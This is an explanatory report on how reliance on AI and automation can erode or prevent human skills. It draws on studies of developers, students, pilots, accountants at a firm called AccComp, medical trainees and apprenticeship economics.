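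The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research. Shen and Tamkin report a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not the 17 implied by Anthropic's averages. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code. Developers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which is probably how they learned. The AI did not save significant time on average, although four of the 26 developers without it failed to finish the second task.

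The trial is evidence of never-skilling, a failure to learn, among people who were experienced in their profession but new to Trio. None of them could use Trio beforehand, so they could not lose that skill, and the quiz did not test whether their general programming skills had declined. Still, developers need to be able to find faults in code when they review what an AI has written.

Results varied with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups. The four developers who had the AI write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Four others, who kept asking the AI to find and fix their errors, took 31 minutes and scored 24%. The seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach,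 the more capable or curious developers may have asked better questions.

Shen and Tamkin predict that the loss will be greater with AI agents, because a developer who has to phrase a question at least thinks about the problem. Their experiment used a chat assistant rather than an agent, and that assistant is old by current standards.

AI can also improve learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that students who could use AI while studying did better on a later test without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. Students with AI access were more likely to break the rules of the first test. Without the rule-breakers, the gain was 0.15 to 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers identified them. Learning without AI raised scores by 1.02 standard deviations, so AI access increased that gain by at most about a quarter.

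*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) credits the trial to Contractor and Reyes and gives its size as 211 participants. It reports that the gains were concentrated among students who had the assistant explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they could no longer use it. This fits the coding study, but here too the students chose how to use the AI, so the difference may come from the students themselves rather than from how they used it.

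Making AI help cheap may be enough to reduce learning, though the evidence is weak. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases. Some could request AI help, but only in the second phase and at a price that the researchers varied. The average reward rate rose in every group, by 1.95 among people without AI, 1.66 where help was expensive and 1.32 where it was cheap. The difference between the no-AI and cheap-help groups passed only a lenient statistical test.

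AI can also give people an ability that lasts only as long as they have access to it. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wiles and colleagues on consultants without a technical background, who could do data science tasks with AI but not afterwards without it. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an exoskeleton. The consultants had not lost any skill, since they could not do the tasks before they used AI.

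### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) examined effort directly in the largest of these studies, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 1,222 people in the United States through an online research platform and analysed the results of 1,058. Participants solved fraction problems in two experiments and answered reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a college admission test, in a third. They were not professionals doing their own jobs. The researchers gave a random half GPT-5 in a sidebar for most of the session, then removed it without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

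In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. The effect of using AI was probably smaller than this gap. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could avoid exclusion by copying the AI's answers. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only six of the 191 in the AI group, which left a stronger control group.

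Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a test beforehand, which removed similar shares of both groups. The gap shrank to six points, with the AI group solving 71% of the problems and the control group 77%. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the control group 7%, but that difference could be due to chance. On the reading questions, the AI group solved 76% and skipped 8%, while the control group solved 89% and skipped 1%.

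Skipping explains only part of the gap. In the repeat experiment, the AI group solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, and the control group about 83%. The AI group may have tried less hard on those problems too, or they may have been worse at them because they had practised less. The control group had just worked through eleven fraction problems on their own. The AI group was given the same problems, but 61% said they had used the AI mainly to get the answers.

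People who asked the AI for answers did worst, solving 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and those who said they had not used the AI at all solved 89%. The groups had started out with similar scores, but participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked it for answers to fraction problems may have cared less about the task to begin with.

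Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the reduced persistence. People who get answers within seconds may come to feel that ordinary work takes too long. They may also never find out what they can do alone, so they give up on problems they could have solved. Both explanations concern motivation and self-knowledge rather than lost skill, and people are unlikely to forget fractions in a session of about 15 minutes.

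The researchers tested people immediately afterwards, so they do not know how long the effect lasts. The result is also difficult to apply to work, because volunteers earned the same $3.40 whatever they answered and had little reason to struggle with a fraction. An endoscopist has more reason to try, since she is accountable to the patient if she misses a tumour. But the Polish doctors also had good reason to look carefully, and they may have slackened anyway.

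### Which skills fade first

Aviation faced this problem decades before generative AI. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying how much automation they could use. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even though they reported little practice. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

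The study is old by the standards of technology, and it tested the pilots only once, so it can't show how good each of them used to be. But it suggests that institutions should worry most about skills of judgement, which the pilots had trouble with. A caseworker has no manual skills comparable to a pilot's, so almost everything she might forget is a skill of this kind.

### What doctors expect

Doctors worry about losing skills to AI, even in fields where it is still rare. Marchi and Corbetta (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, surveyed 118 specialists in ten countries who examine and treat lungs with instruments such as the bronchoscope. They based the questionnaire partly on a typology of deskilling from a review of the problem in medicine by Natali and colleagues. Of the respondents, 73% were concerned that routine use of AI would erode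 skills they already had, and 83% that it would keep trainees from developing expert skills. In addition, 74% saw a risk that their institutions would become fragile if the AI failed or was unavailable. Still, 87% thought the technology had high clinical potential.

These are expectations, since Marchi and Corbetta did not test anyone's skill, and they say that most of the settings they surveyed use little or no AI. They recruited through professional networks, so people interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond. Only 38% of respondents had been familiar with automation bias, but 81% considered it clinically relevant once the questionnaire had defined it, and the higher figure may partly reflect the wording of the definition.

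Papers can also add to the concern by overstating the studies they cite. Marchi and Corbetta cite the Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues as the first prospective demonstration that AI exposure causes loss of skill in a clinic. Budzyń and colleagues describe the study as retrospective and observational, and conclude only that exposure "might reduce" detection.

### What each study can show

| Study | Design | What it measured | What it can show |
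|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Before-and-after comparison of records, 19 experienced endoscopists | Adenomas found without AI, while AI was in use on other days | Unaided performance fell; AI, a different mix of patients or a heavier workload could be the cause |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Prospective trial with three phases in a fixed order, 13 endoscopists | Polyps of at least 5 mm, before, during and after AI use | No large lasting loss among experienced doctors; a modest one remains possible |
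| Okumura and colleagues | Three-year study with matched patients, 53 endoscopists | Adenomas found with and without AI | Unaided performance can hold up or improve; general experience may explain it |
| Shen and Tamkin | Randomised trial, 52 software developers | Quiz on a new library, straight after the tasks | AI can hinder learning; says nothing about skills people already had |
| Contractor and Reyes | Randomised trial, 211 participants | Test without AI, at once and a week later | AI can help learning, at least for a week |
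| Liu and colleagues | Three randomised experiments, 1,058 people analysed | Problems solved and skipped just after losing AI | Short AI use can worsen unaided work; cannot separate low effort from missed practice |
| Casner and colleagues | Simulator study, 16 airline pilots | Manual control and the thinking behind it | Judgement may fade before manual skill; no record of the pilots' earlier ability |
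| Marchi and Corbetta | Survey, 118 lung specialists | Opinions about the risk | Specialists are worried; no evidence that anyone has lost skill |

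## How can an organisation lose a skill without noticing?

An organisation can lose a skill without noticing if software does the work that used to require it. If software writes the reports, for example, they still go out on time and nobody complains, so managers have no reason to ask whether their staff could still write one until the software stops working.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm that lost a skill without noticing. The firm, which the researchers gave the pseudonym AccComp, is in Northern Europe and has nearly 1,000 employees. Between 2016 and 2020, they conducted 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 of them at AccComp. They found the case by accident while asking accountants about automation in general, when three experienced accountants said they were struggling with a task that software used to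 do for them.

### What happened at AccComp

The task was accounting for fixed assets, such as the buildings, machinery and vehicles that a company keeps for years. Accountants spread the cost of an asset over its useful life, and the amount they write off each year is called depreciation. In AccComp's country, a company's accounts and its tax return can show different depreciation for the same asset, and somebody has to track the difference. Suppose a client writes off €10,000 of a machine's cost each year in its accounts but deducts only €6,000 on its tax return. After five years the difference is €20,000, which is hard to trace if nobody has recorded it each year. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn this work mainly by doing it.

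Until 2008, AccComp's accountants did much of their asset accounting by hand. That year the firm introduced FAMSyst, a program made for this work. The accountants entered the price of each asset and a depreciation method, and FAMSyst calculated the depreciation, allocated the differences and produced a report that looked just like the tax agency's form. Its supplier updated it whenever the law changed. The program also supplied answers to questions that tax officials were likely to ask. Before FAMSyst, the accountants had dealt with the tax agency routinely because their reports often contained errors, but afterwards they rarely heard from it.

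FAMSyst worked for seven years without visible error. In 2015, upper management replaced it and the firm's main accounting system with one standard system that had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. They had asked for certain features in the new system, but one accountant recalled that the people choosing the features left out a "luxury feature" without knowing that it was the allocation of depreciation differences (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*). The accountants could not warn them because they did not know everything that FAMSyst did.

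Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets did not match. Nobody had allocated the depreciation differences since FAMSyst stopped doing it. Amy, one of the accountants, said they had not known that FAMSyst did this or that anyone needed to. AccComp called in consultants from FAMSyst's supplier, who reconstructed the missing figures in a spreadsheet and produced correct tax reports. According to another accountant, a client asked how it could trust AccComp's figures now, and the firm would have faced sanctions if it had not fixed the problem.

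Carol, who ran the unit, was still highly proficient in fixed-asset accounting and was surprised to find that her staff were not. When she asked one accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the FAMSyst report.

Sue had years of experience with fixed assets but had forgotten part of what she knew, which is deskilling. Amy joined at about the time FAMSyst arrived, so she never learned to do the work by hand, which is never-skilling. The one colleague whose job was to stay up to date left the firm. As a result, the accountants could no longer do work that their unit had done for at least a decade before 2008.

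### Why the loss feeds on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case with system dynamics, a method for mapping how the effects of an action feed back into its causes. They start from a known pattern called "shifting the burden", in which a quick remedy relieves a symptom but weakens the lasting remedy. For example, a tired person who drinks coffee instead of getting more sleep feels better at first but comes to need more coffee.

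The accountants at AccComp had a burdensome task. One way to ease the burden was to get good at the task, since people who do a task attentively become faster and find it less burdensome, but this takes years. Handing the task to software brought relief at once, and the accountants then had little reason to keep developing their skill.

Relying on the software also made them complacent, and they let three habits lapse:

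- **Knowing what is being done.** They stopped following how FAMSyst arrived at its figures.
- **Keeping knowledge current.** They stopped keeping up with tax law. Amy often tuned out during internal training because the software already took account of any changes.
- **Checking the output.** They sent reports to the tax agency without examining them, although they were legally responsible for them. When the agency had a question, an accountant called Mary copied FAMSyst's suggested reply without thinking much about it.

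These habits had kept the accountants in practice. To check a tax report, for example, an accountant has to work out roughly what the figures should be. When she stops checking, her skill declines and the task becomes harder to do alone. She then has more reason to leave it to the software, so she practises even less. While FAMSyst was running, the work felt easier every year, and the accountants had no occasion to notice that they were becoming less able to do it unaided.

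A second loop involved management. FAMSyst freed the accountants to do other work, so the firm's performance improved. Managers saw this benefit and no harm, so they had no business reason to enforce training, and the accountants' attention slipped further. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think outside pressure can counteract this loop in professions that strictly require their members to stay competent, such as those in hospitals. They found no such pressure at AccComp.

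The model is plausible, but the researchers built it after the events, to fit what people had told them. It doesn't measure how strong each link is, and they acknowledge that they can't say exactly when the skills were lost. They discussed it with four practitioners at two other accounting companies, who considered the problem real and the model useful, but these discussions didn't test whether the model has the causes right.

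### Why the safeguards failed

AccComp had taken precautions, and FAMSyst provided explanations of its work. A user could press a key to see the steps behind a procedure, or extract a spreadsheet showing how the program had calculated a value. The accountants rarely did either, and John, their team leader, later said they should have used the explanations more. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that the explanations even encouraged reliance on the program, because the accountants felt they could look something up if they needed to.

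Training did not help much either. The supplier held seminars and AccComp ran internal sessions, but only one accountant had to attend the external training. The firm encouraged the others to go, and it never tested their skills in fixed-asset accounting.

The accountant who had to attend was the "key user", whom AccComp had appointed to learn about changes in the rules and pass them on. This gave the firm a designated expert, but it also made it easier for everyone else to stop learning. The firm's knowledge then depended largely on one person staying. The key user was unhappy that management was withdrawing FAMSyst and left soon afterwards.

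Withdrawing FAMSyst made the key user's knowledge essential, and it was probably also why the key user left. A manager who treated these as independent risks might have underestimated the chance that the firm would lose both its software and its expert at about the same time. Other institutions could face the same problem if they rely on one employee to understand a system, because that employee's position and interest in the job may depend on the system.

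Some people at AccComp apparently saw the danger, as one theme the researchers identified in the interviews was that people raised the possibility of skill erosion but did not act on it. John, however, said they had not recognised the risk at the time.

### Why managers saw nothing

Managers usually judge a unit by its output, and at AccComp the software, FAMSyst, kept the output good. The supplier's sales manager said that people could use the program with quite limited knowledge of fixed assets. If a team of experts and a team that knew little about the subject both entered the same data correctly, they would produce the same reports. Managers could not tell the two teams apart by counting reports, errors or missed deadlines.

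Some of the signs that managers look for improved while skill declined. Reports contained fewer errors, the tax agency asked fewer questions and the accountants had more time for other work. The agency's questions had alerted the accountants to their mistakes and made them think about the rules, so with fewer questions they had less feedback to learn from.

Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, told Athow (2025), in *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating*, that FAMSyst was in a way "too perfect", and asked why a company would put something on its agenda when there are no problems. Social Europe's opinion piece *AI's Real Danger Is What It Does Well* similarly says that institutions using AI fail to notice the loss of skill "because output holds". To discover the loss, AccComp's managers would have had to examine the accountants' skills instead of the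 reports, for example by asking one of them to work through a case without FAMSyst.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call this kind of deskilling latent because it stays hidden while the system works. A 2026 article in The Conversation, by an author at Drexel University, uses a related term, "latent risk", for a situation in which authority, responsibility and capability become separated. AccComp is a clear example. The accountants were responsible for the tax reports. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues say that misconduct in such reports can lead to higher taxes for the company and, in extreme cases, a prison sentence for the accountant. The capability to produce the reports lay mostly with the FAMSyst software, its supplier and the key user. Upper management had the authority to withdraw the software but did not fully understand how much the accountants depended on it.

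Authority can safely be separated from skill when the person in charge knows who has the skill. A hospital director has authority over operations that she could not perform, but she knows which surgeons can. At AccComp, management made its decision without knowing who could still do the work. Similarly, if the city's finance department cancelled the contract to save money, it might assume that the people in the city office who sign decisions can also write them.

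### How AccComp recovered and what it cost

The accountants began with FAMSyst's old records, which they could still open offline for longstanding clients. They extracted spreadsheets and tried to work out how the program had arrived at its figures, which helped them solve some of the simpler cases. They also studied the law and the FAMSyst manual, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret tax rules. For the hardest cases, AccComp bought advice from the supplier of FAMSyst, the software it had dropped.

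The firm held workshops in which the accountants solved example cases together, and sent them to courses at the Chamber of Commerce. This time attendance was mandatory. The accountants also wrote manuals so that the knowledge would not depend on anyone's memory. By mid-2017, about two years after the withdrawal, their skills were clearly improving.

AccComp's losses included fees for consultants and courses, working hours, and at least one client's trust. One accountant had done mostly general accounting before the change, with some fixed-asset work, but afterwards fixed assets took up most of her time, which she saw as a change for the worse. Her manager said that profit margins in outsourced accounting were thin and that the manual work took a great deal of time. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues don't put a figure on the losses, and nobody has calculated whether they exceeded what FAMSyst had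 saved in seven years, so the case does not show that buying FAMSyst was a mistake.

The decision to withdraw FAMSyst frustrated the manager, but he also saw an advantage in it. Accountants who understand the work can tell when a number makes no sense, and he thought the accountants were regaining this ability. AccComp later tried to automate some of the repetitive steps in the new system. It also began expecting the accountants to solve problems themselves and go to the team leader only as a last resort.

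### What one case can show about AI

AccComp is a single case, and only four of the people interviewed had lost skill. The interviews began about a year after FAMSyst was withdrawn and relied on memories going back to 2008. Nobody had tested the accountants' skills before the system arrived or when it was withdrawn. The accountants also wanted its functions back, which gave them a reason to emphasise how hard the work was without it. Some of their difficulties came from a badly planned change of systems, which would have added to the workload of even a highly skilled team.

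The case also can't show how common the problem is. The researchers noticed AccComp because something had gone wrong there, and they would not have noticed a firm that withdrew similar software without trouble. Other firms that did have trouble may prefer not to disclose it.

FAMSyst was conventional software that applied rules written by people, not machine learning. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call both "cognitive automation". An organisation using AI should be able to lose a skill the same way AccComp did, because the loss depended on how reliable the software was and how much of the task it did, not on how it worked internally. Social Europe's *AI Didn’t Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking* likewise warns that reliable AI tools make people inattentive.

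The consequences could be worse with AI. FAMSyst was almost always right, so the accountants' loss of skill did little harm until management withdrew the system. Generative AI makes mistakes while it is in use, so an institution needs people every day who can recognise them. Bainbridge observed that operators whose alarms went off all day stayed in practice, and frequent AI mistakes might have the same effect. The most dangerous system may be one that people stop checking because it is usually right, even though it still makes enough mistakes to do serious harm.

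An AI system can also change without the institution deciding to change it. FAMSyst usually changed because the law had changed, and the supplier told users what was different and why. Joona Ruissalo, the other researcher Athow interviewed, pointed out that an instruction to an AI system may give accurate results for a long time and then stop doing so because the supplier has replaced the underlying model. He gave the example of OpenAI moving users from its GPT-4 models to GPT-5.

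The skill could also be harder to recover. FAMSyst followed fixed rules, which the accountants could partly reconstruct from its records, and its supplier employed people who understood fixed-asset accounting. The company behind a general-purpose AI model may have nobody who knows how to assess a disability claim. The city office would still have its old AI drafts, but some of them would be wrong, and caseworkers who used them to relearn the job could learn those mistakes.

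## How will new experts be trained if AI does the beginners' work?

No profession has a proven answer yet. AccComp, the accounting firm whose staff lost the skill of accounting for fixed assets, recovered because people elsewhere still had it. The firm bought advice from its old supplier and sent its accountants on courses. If a whole profession stops training beginners, its firms will eventually have nobody to advise them or teach the courses.

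### How beginners pay for their training

Much of a beginner's work is dull. Junior lawyers review basic contracts, junior programmers write routine code, and helpdesk staff reset passwords. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes such jobs as an apprenticeship, in which the tasks are worth little individually but together teach the judgement a senior role requires. For example, a lawyer who has read 400 ordinary leases will notice a strange clause in the next one.

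Beginners also learn from the people they work for. Enrique Ide's paper *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* treats junior work as a way of passing on tacit knowledge. It cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues of engineers at a Fortune 500 firm. The study used office closures and later return-to-office orders to compare engineers who sat near experienced colleagues with those who didn't. Younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code, and other companies were more likely to poach them.

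The economist Gary Becker argued that firms won't pay to teach general skills, because a rival can hire the worker afterwards. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano explains that employers get around this by designing junior jobs so that beginners bring in revenue while they learn. A law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, so it may have recovered the cost of training her by the time she leaves. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses that income and much of its reason to train her.

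A firm that hires fewer juniors keeps all the money it saves but bears only part of the later shortage of experienced staff. Suppose ten law firms of equal size recruit from the same pool of experienced lawyers. If one halves its junior intake, all ten share the shortage, and that firm can still hire lawyers the other nine trained. Every firm has the same incentive, so all ten may cut their intake even though they would all be better off if none did. The city office has a similar problem, since a caseworker it has trained can leave for a law firm that handles benefit appeals.

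### A shortage that takes eight years to appear

Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts. Each year 4% of them retire and 40 trainees qualify after eight years' training, so the number stays at 1,000. Suppose employers then halve the yearly intake of trainees to 20.

The number of experts stays the same for eight years, because everyone who qualifies in that time started before the cut. In the ninth year 20 people qualify and 40 retire, which leaves 980 experts. The following year 39 retire, which leaves about 961. The decline slows as fewer experts remain to retire, and the number approaches 500, where the 4% who retire each year equal the 20 who qualify.

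Employers save on wages from the first year and see no shortage until the ninth. Even if they then restore the full intake immediately, eight more small cohorts are already in training, so the number of experts keeps falling for another eight years, to about 846. Eight years after that, it has recovered only to about 889.

Faster training would help only modestly. If AI tutors cut the training from eight years to six, employers would discover the shortage sooner and could repair it sooner. Each expert might also work two years longer. At a retirement rate of 4% a year, the average career lasts 25 years. If it lasted 27, 20 new experts a year would eventually sustain a profession of 540 people rather than 500.

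The example assumes that society still needs 1,000 experts. If AI halves the need, 500 are enough. The example also assumes that everyone who qualifies has the skill. If employers kept taking 40 trainees a year but half of each new intake never learned to work without AI, the professional register would still list 1,000 names while the number of people with the skill fell towards 500.

### When an apprentice is still worth hiring

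In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Luis Rayo, an economist at the Kellogg School of Management, model the bargain between a firm and its trainees. According to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), they assume that apprentices can't afford to pay for training and can't simply promise to pay later. Apprentices therefore work in exchange for training, and the firm prolongs the training to get more work from them.

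AI changes this bargain in two ways. It does the simplest work almost for free, so an apprentice has to know more before she is worth anything to the firm. It also makes highly trained people more productive. Garicano and Rayo compare these effects using the ratio of a fully trained worker's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above the mathematical constant *e* (about 2.718), training is at least as profitable for the firm as it was before AI. If it is below *e*, the firm has less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI may end the arrangement.

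A simplified version of the bargain gives the same threshold. Suppose a trained worker produces *X* a year and the firm keeps everything an apprentice produces until her training ends. She could leave at any time and live on what she can already produce, so the firm has to hold some knowledge back. At an interest rate *r*, an income that starts in *T* years is worth *e*^(−*rT*) times as much as the same income starting today. So with *T* years of training left, she will stay only if she can produce at most *X* × *e*^(−*rT*) a year on her own.

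If the firm teaches her as fast as this limit allows, its earnings from a training period of *T* years, valued at the start, are *X* × *T* × *e*^(−*rT*). Longer training gives the firm more years of her work, but she produces less in the early ones. Earnings are highest when *T* = 1/*r*, which is ten years at an interest rate of 10%. The apprentice then starts out producing *X*/*e*, or about 37% of what a trained worker produces. AI changes this schedule only if it produces more than that. An apprentice who starts at 37% is then worth nothing to the firm, so the firm must teach her more on her first day and has less knowledge to trade for her labour afterwards.

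Suppose a trained lawyer using AI produces work worth $300 an hour, and a novice just good enough to outperform AI produces work worth $100. The ratio is 3, which in the model is high enough to guarantee that the firm will earn as much from apprentices as it used to. If better AI raises these figures to $330 and $150, both lawyers are more productive, but the ratio drops to 2.2, which is too low for that guarantee. The firm may still hire apprentices.

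Kellogg Insight lists several ways to preserve the bargain. Trainees could agree to work for lower pay long after they qualify, or governments could offer grants and loans, although both are costly. Rayo prefers to change education so that graduates can already do more than AI alone when they start work. The model is about profit, but a public institution can choose to train people at a loss. The city office never earned $400 an hour from its junior caseworkers, so whether it trains any depends on its budget and on whether anyone in charge expects to need them.

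### Learning from weaker mentors

Training can get worse even if every beginner still finds a job. In Ide's model, people work one period as novices and the next as experts, and each novice ends up exactly as skilled as the expert she worked for. The best experts take on several novices each, so their methods spread from one generation to the next, and the economy grows.

When machines take over more routine tasks, the best experts need fewer novices. The displaced novices move to less skilled experts, learn less and later become weaker mentors themselves. They have no money to pay the best experts for training, and they can't borrow it because a bank can't seize tacit knowledge if they fail to repay. The best experts therefore have no financial reason to consider what their teaching would have been worth to later generations.

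Ide illustrates the result with assumed values: automation reduces the number of novices per expert from 1.7 to 1.2. In his model, output jumps about 68% when experts adopt the automation, but growth per generation falls from about 30% to 10%. Three generations later, output is already slightly lower than it would have been without it. None of these numbers is an estimate for a real economy.

The conclusion changes if the machines greatly reduce the time experts spend on supervision. The best experts can then run more projects and may train more novices. New tasks for novices also raise growth, and automating tasks from which novices learn nothing does no harm. In the city office, software could copy applicants' addresses into a form without reducing what beginners learn, but software that compares two conflicting medical reports would deprive them of the cases from which they learn most.

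Ide has no direct evidence that AI is moving beginners to weaker mentors, but research on other shocks suggests that a first job can matter for decades. He cites Oyer's finding that economists who entered a weak academic job market got lower-ranked positions and later produced less research.

### When people stop adding to shared knowledge

Experts also create knowledge that other people use, and AI could give them less reason to do so. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community whose members need both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of the particular case to make a good decision. In the model, people who make an effort to learn acquire some of both.

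A caseworker who phones a doctor about an applicant learns what is wrong with that applicant. She may also learn that the doctor's clinic tends to understate pain, which will help her colleagues with later cases. But she makes the call for the case in front of her. If an AI agent gives her good advice on that case, she skips the call, and her colleagues learn nothing about the clinic.

In the model, each person reasonably puts less effort into learning, because the AI's advice is good and learning is hard work. The shared stock of knowledge then shrinks. With less general knowledge to build on, people gain less from an hour of study, so they study even less. If AI advice is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply, general knowledge eventually disappears. More accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off in the long run. MIT's summary of the policy implications describes a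 temporary moratorium on agentic AI to rebuild public knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy.

Better ways of pooling what people learn make a collapse less likely. In the city office, caseworkers could record what they find out about each clinic in a shared file. The collapse doesn't happen if people keep learning almost as much with AI as they did before. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider AI that generates new data by itself. Some general knowledge then survives, but the other results still hold unless such data can fully replace human learning.

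*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that nobody has measured how strongly people reduce their effort, which is the crucial quantity, and that it is becoming hard to defend the assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge. It also rejects deliberately inaccurate AI as politically and commercially unworkable in most cases. Under such a policy, an office that decides disability claims would also have to accept more wrong drafts now to protect knowledge later. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins criticises the model for treating each generation as a set of identical people who never overlap with the next. She argues that including older people who pass on what they know would change the results about collapse.

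There is evidence for part of the mechanism. Studies cited by Acemoglu and colleagues found that activity fell on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, as people turned to AI for help. They also found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. These studies show that people are contributing less to shared knowledge, but not that the knowledge is disappearing.

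### Never-skilling and mis-skilling in medicine

Medical researchers have described in more detail how a beginner can work for years without learning the job. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Berzin and Topol introduced deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling together as three risks, and Ke and colleagues developed the idea of never-skilling for medical education. In *Nature Medicine* in May 2026, Ke and colleagues warn that trainees who rely on AI in their early years may never develop the reasoning they need to practise safely on their own (quoted in Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup*, 2026).

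They propose three processes behind it, which Cottingham (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, summarises. Suppose a student sees a patient with chest pain and asks an AI system for the diagnosis:

- **Competency acquisition failure.** The AI supplies the answer, so she never has to list the possible causes and rule them out.
- **Calibration deficit.** She doesn't learn when she can trust the AI and when she needs to check it.
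- **Metacognitive erosion.** She doesn't learn to monitor her own reasoning, so she may not notice when she is unsure.

Mis-skilling may be harder for her to notice. If the AI falsely tells her that a normal electrocardiogram rules out a heart attack, she may apply that rule for the rest of her career and teach it to her own students. A doctor who never learned to assess chest pain may know this and ask a colleague, but one who has learned a false rule sees no reason to ask. Experienced doctors can be mis-skilled too. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points to clinicians who drop a correct first judgement after wrong advice from AI.

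Ke and colleagues acknowledge that there is no direct evidence of never-skilling from medical training. They base their concern on learning theory and on early signs from other fields, such as the trial in which software developers learned less about a new code library when they had access to AI. To find direct evidence, researchers would have to follow trainees with different levels of access to AI and test them without it once they qualify.

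The evidence for mis-skilling is also incomplete. *AI as Teammate* cites an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which misleading AI explanations made medical students less accurate than students who got no explanation, and their confidence stopped matching whether they were right. This shows that a bad explanation can mislead students while they are reading it. To show mis-skilling, the researchers would have to test the students again later and find that they still believed the error.

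*AI as Teammate* cites a survey in which 85.5% of graduate medical trainees said they used AI for clinical decisions, writing or research, and 97.1% had received no formal teaching about it. Teachers also cannot rely on students to notice gaps in their own skills. In a study of 157 first-year medical students who examined virtual patients, between 95% and 98% overestimated how well they had done.

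### What hiring figures reveal

Economists have studied AI's effect on beginners mainly through employment records. Ide cites Hosseini and Lichtinger, who found that firms adopting generative AI cut junior employment by 9% relative to other firms, while senior employment did not change. The "Canaries" study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 16% relative decline in early-career employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. The title of their August 2026 update begins "No Widespread Displacement", but the update found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

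Other researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Johnston and Makridis found that younger workers gained jobs and pay as AI spread, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the data in that study are too coarse to show the losses. De Souza found that AI in Brazil displaced young workers in administrative jobs but helped them in production jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard found little effect on earnings in Denmark, even though many people there use chatbots at work. David Rotman reports in *MIT Technology Review* that unemployment is lower in the US jobs most exposed to AI than in less exposed ones.

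An occupation can have low unemployment even if it has fewer openings for beginners. A graduate who has never had a job is not yet counted in any occupation, so she can be out of work without raising the unemployment rate for programmers, for example.

Junior hiring can also fall for reasons other than AI. Remote work may be one, because many of the jobs most exposed to AI are desk jobs that people can do from home. If beginners learn less when they rarely sit near senior colleagues, as the study of engineers suggests, an employer with remote staff has a reason to prefer experienced applicants whether or not it uses AI.

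Even if AI did cause a fall in junior hiring, that would be weak evidence about skill. A firm that hires five trainees instead of ten may teach those five better, because each gets more of a senior colleague's time. The five it turned away may find good training elsewhere or leave the profession. Ide points out that the data don't yet show where they go. A hospital could also hire as many junior doctors as ever, even if none of them learned to make a diagnosis without AI. An institution can find out whether its trainees have learned such skills only by testing them.

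### Teaching with AI

AI may also become a good teacher. Nan Liu of Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore, who co-wrote the article on never-skilling, told Cottingham that AI can give students more cases than any one hospital sees, with instant feedback at each student's level. Andy Qiao, a medical student in New York, practised psychiatric interviews with an AI tool and felt less anxious when he met real patients. A beginner in the city office could practise this way on invented files with known answers, including cases of rare diseases she might otherwise not see for years.

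The trial by Contractor and Reyes, in which AI helped students learn, gives this idea some support, but it followed them for only a week, far less than eight years of professional training. Better performance with AI is also easy to mistake for learning. Ide cites research in which customer-support agents with an AI assistant solved about 15% more problems per hour, but that figure measures their performance while they could see the assistant's suggestions.

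Laurah Turner, who leads AI education at the University of Cincinnati's medical school, told Cottingham that skills decline when AI replaces mental effort and that there are early signs they improve when AI requires it. After students there handed in personal reflections written by ChatGPT, she adapted an AI coach to lead them through the reflection step by step, rather than banning AI from the assignment. She is still reviewing the results, and acknowledged that researchers have not yet run studies that properly compare these uses.

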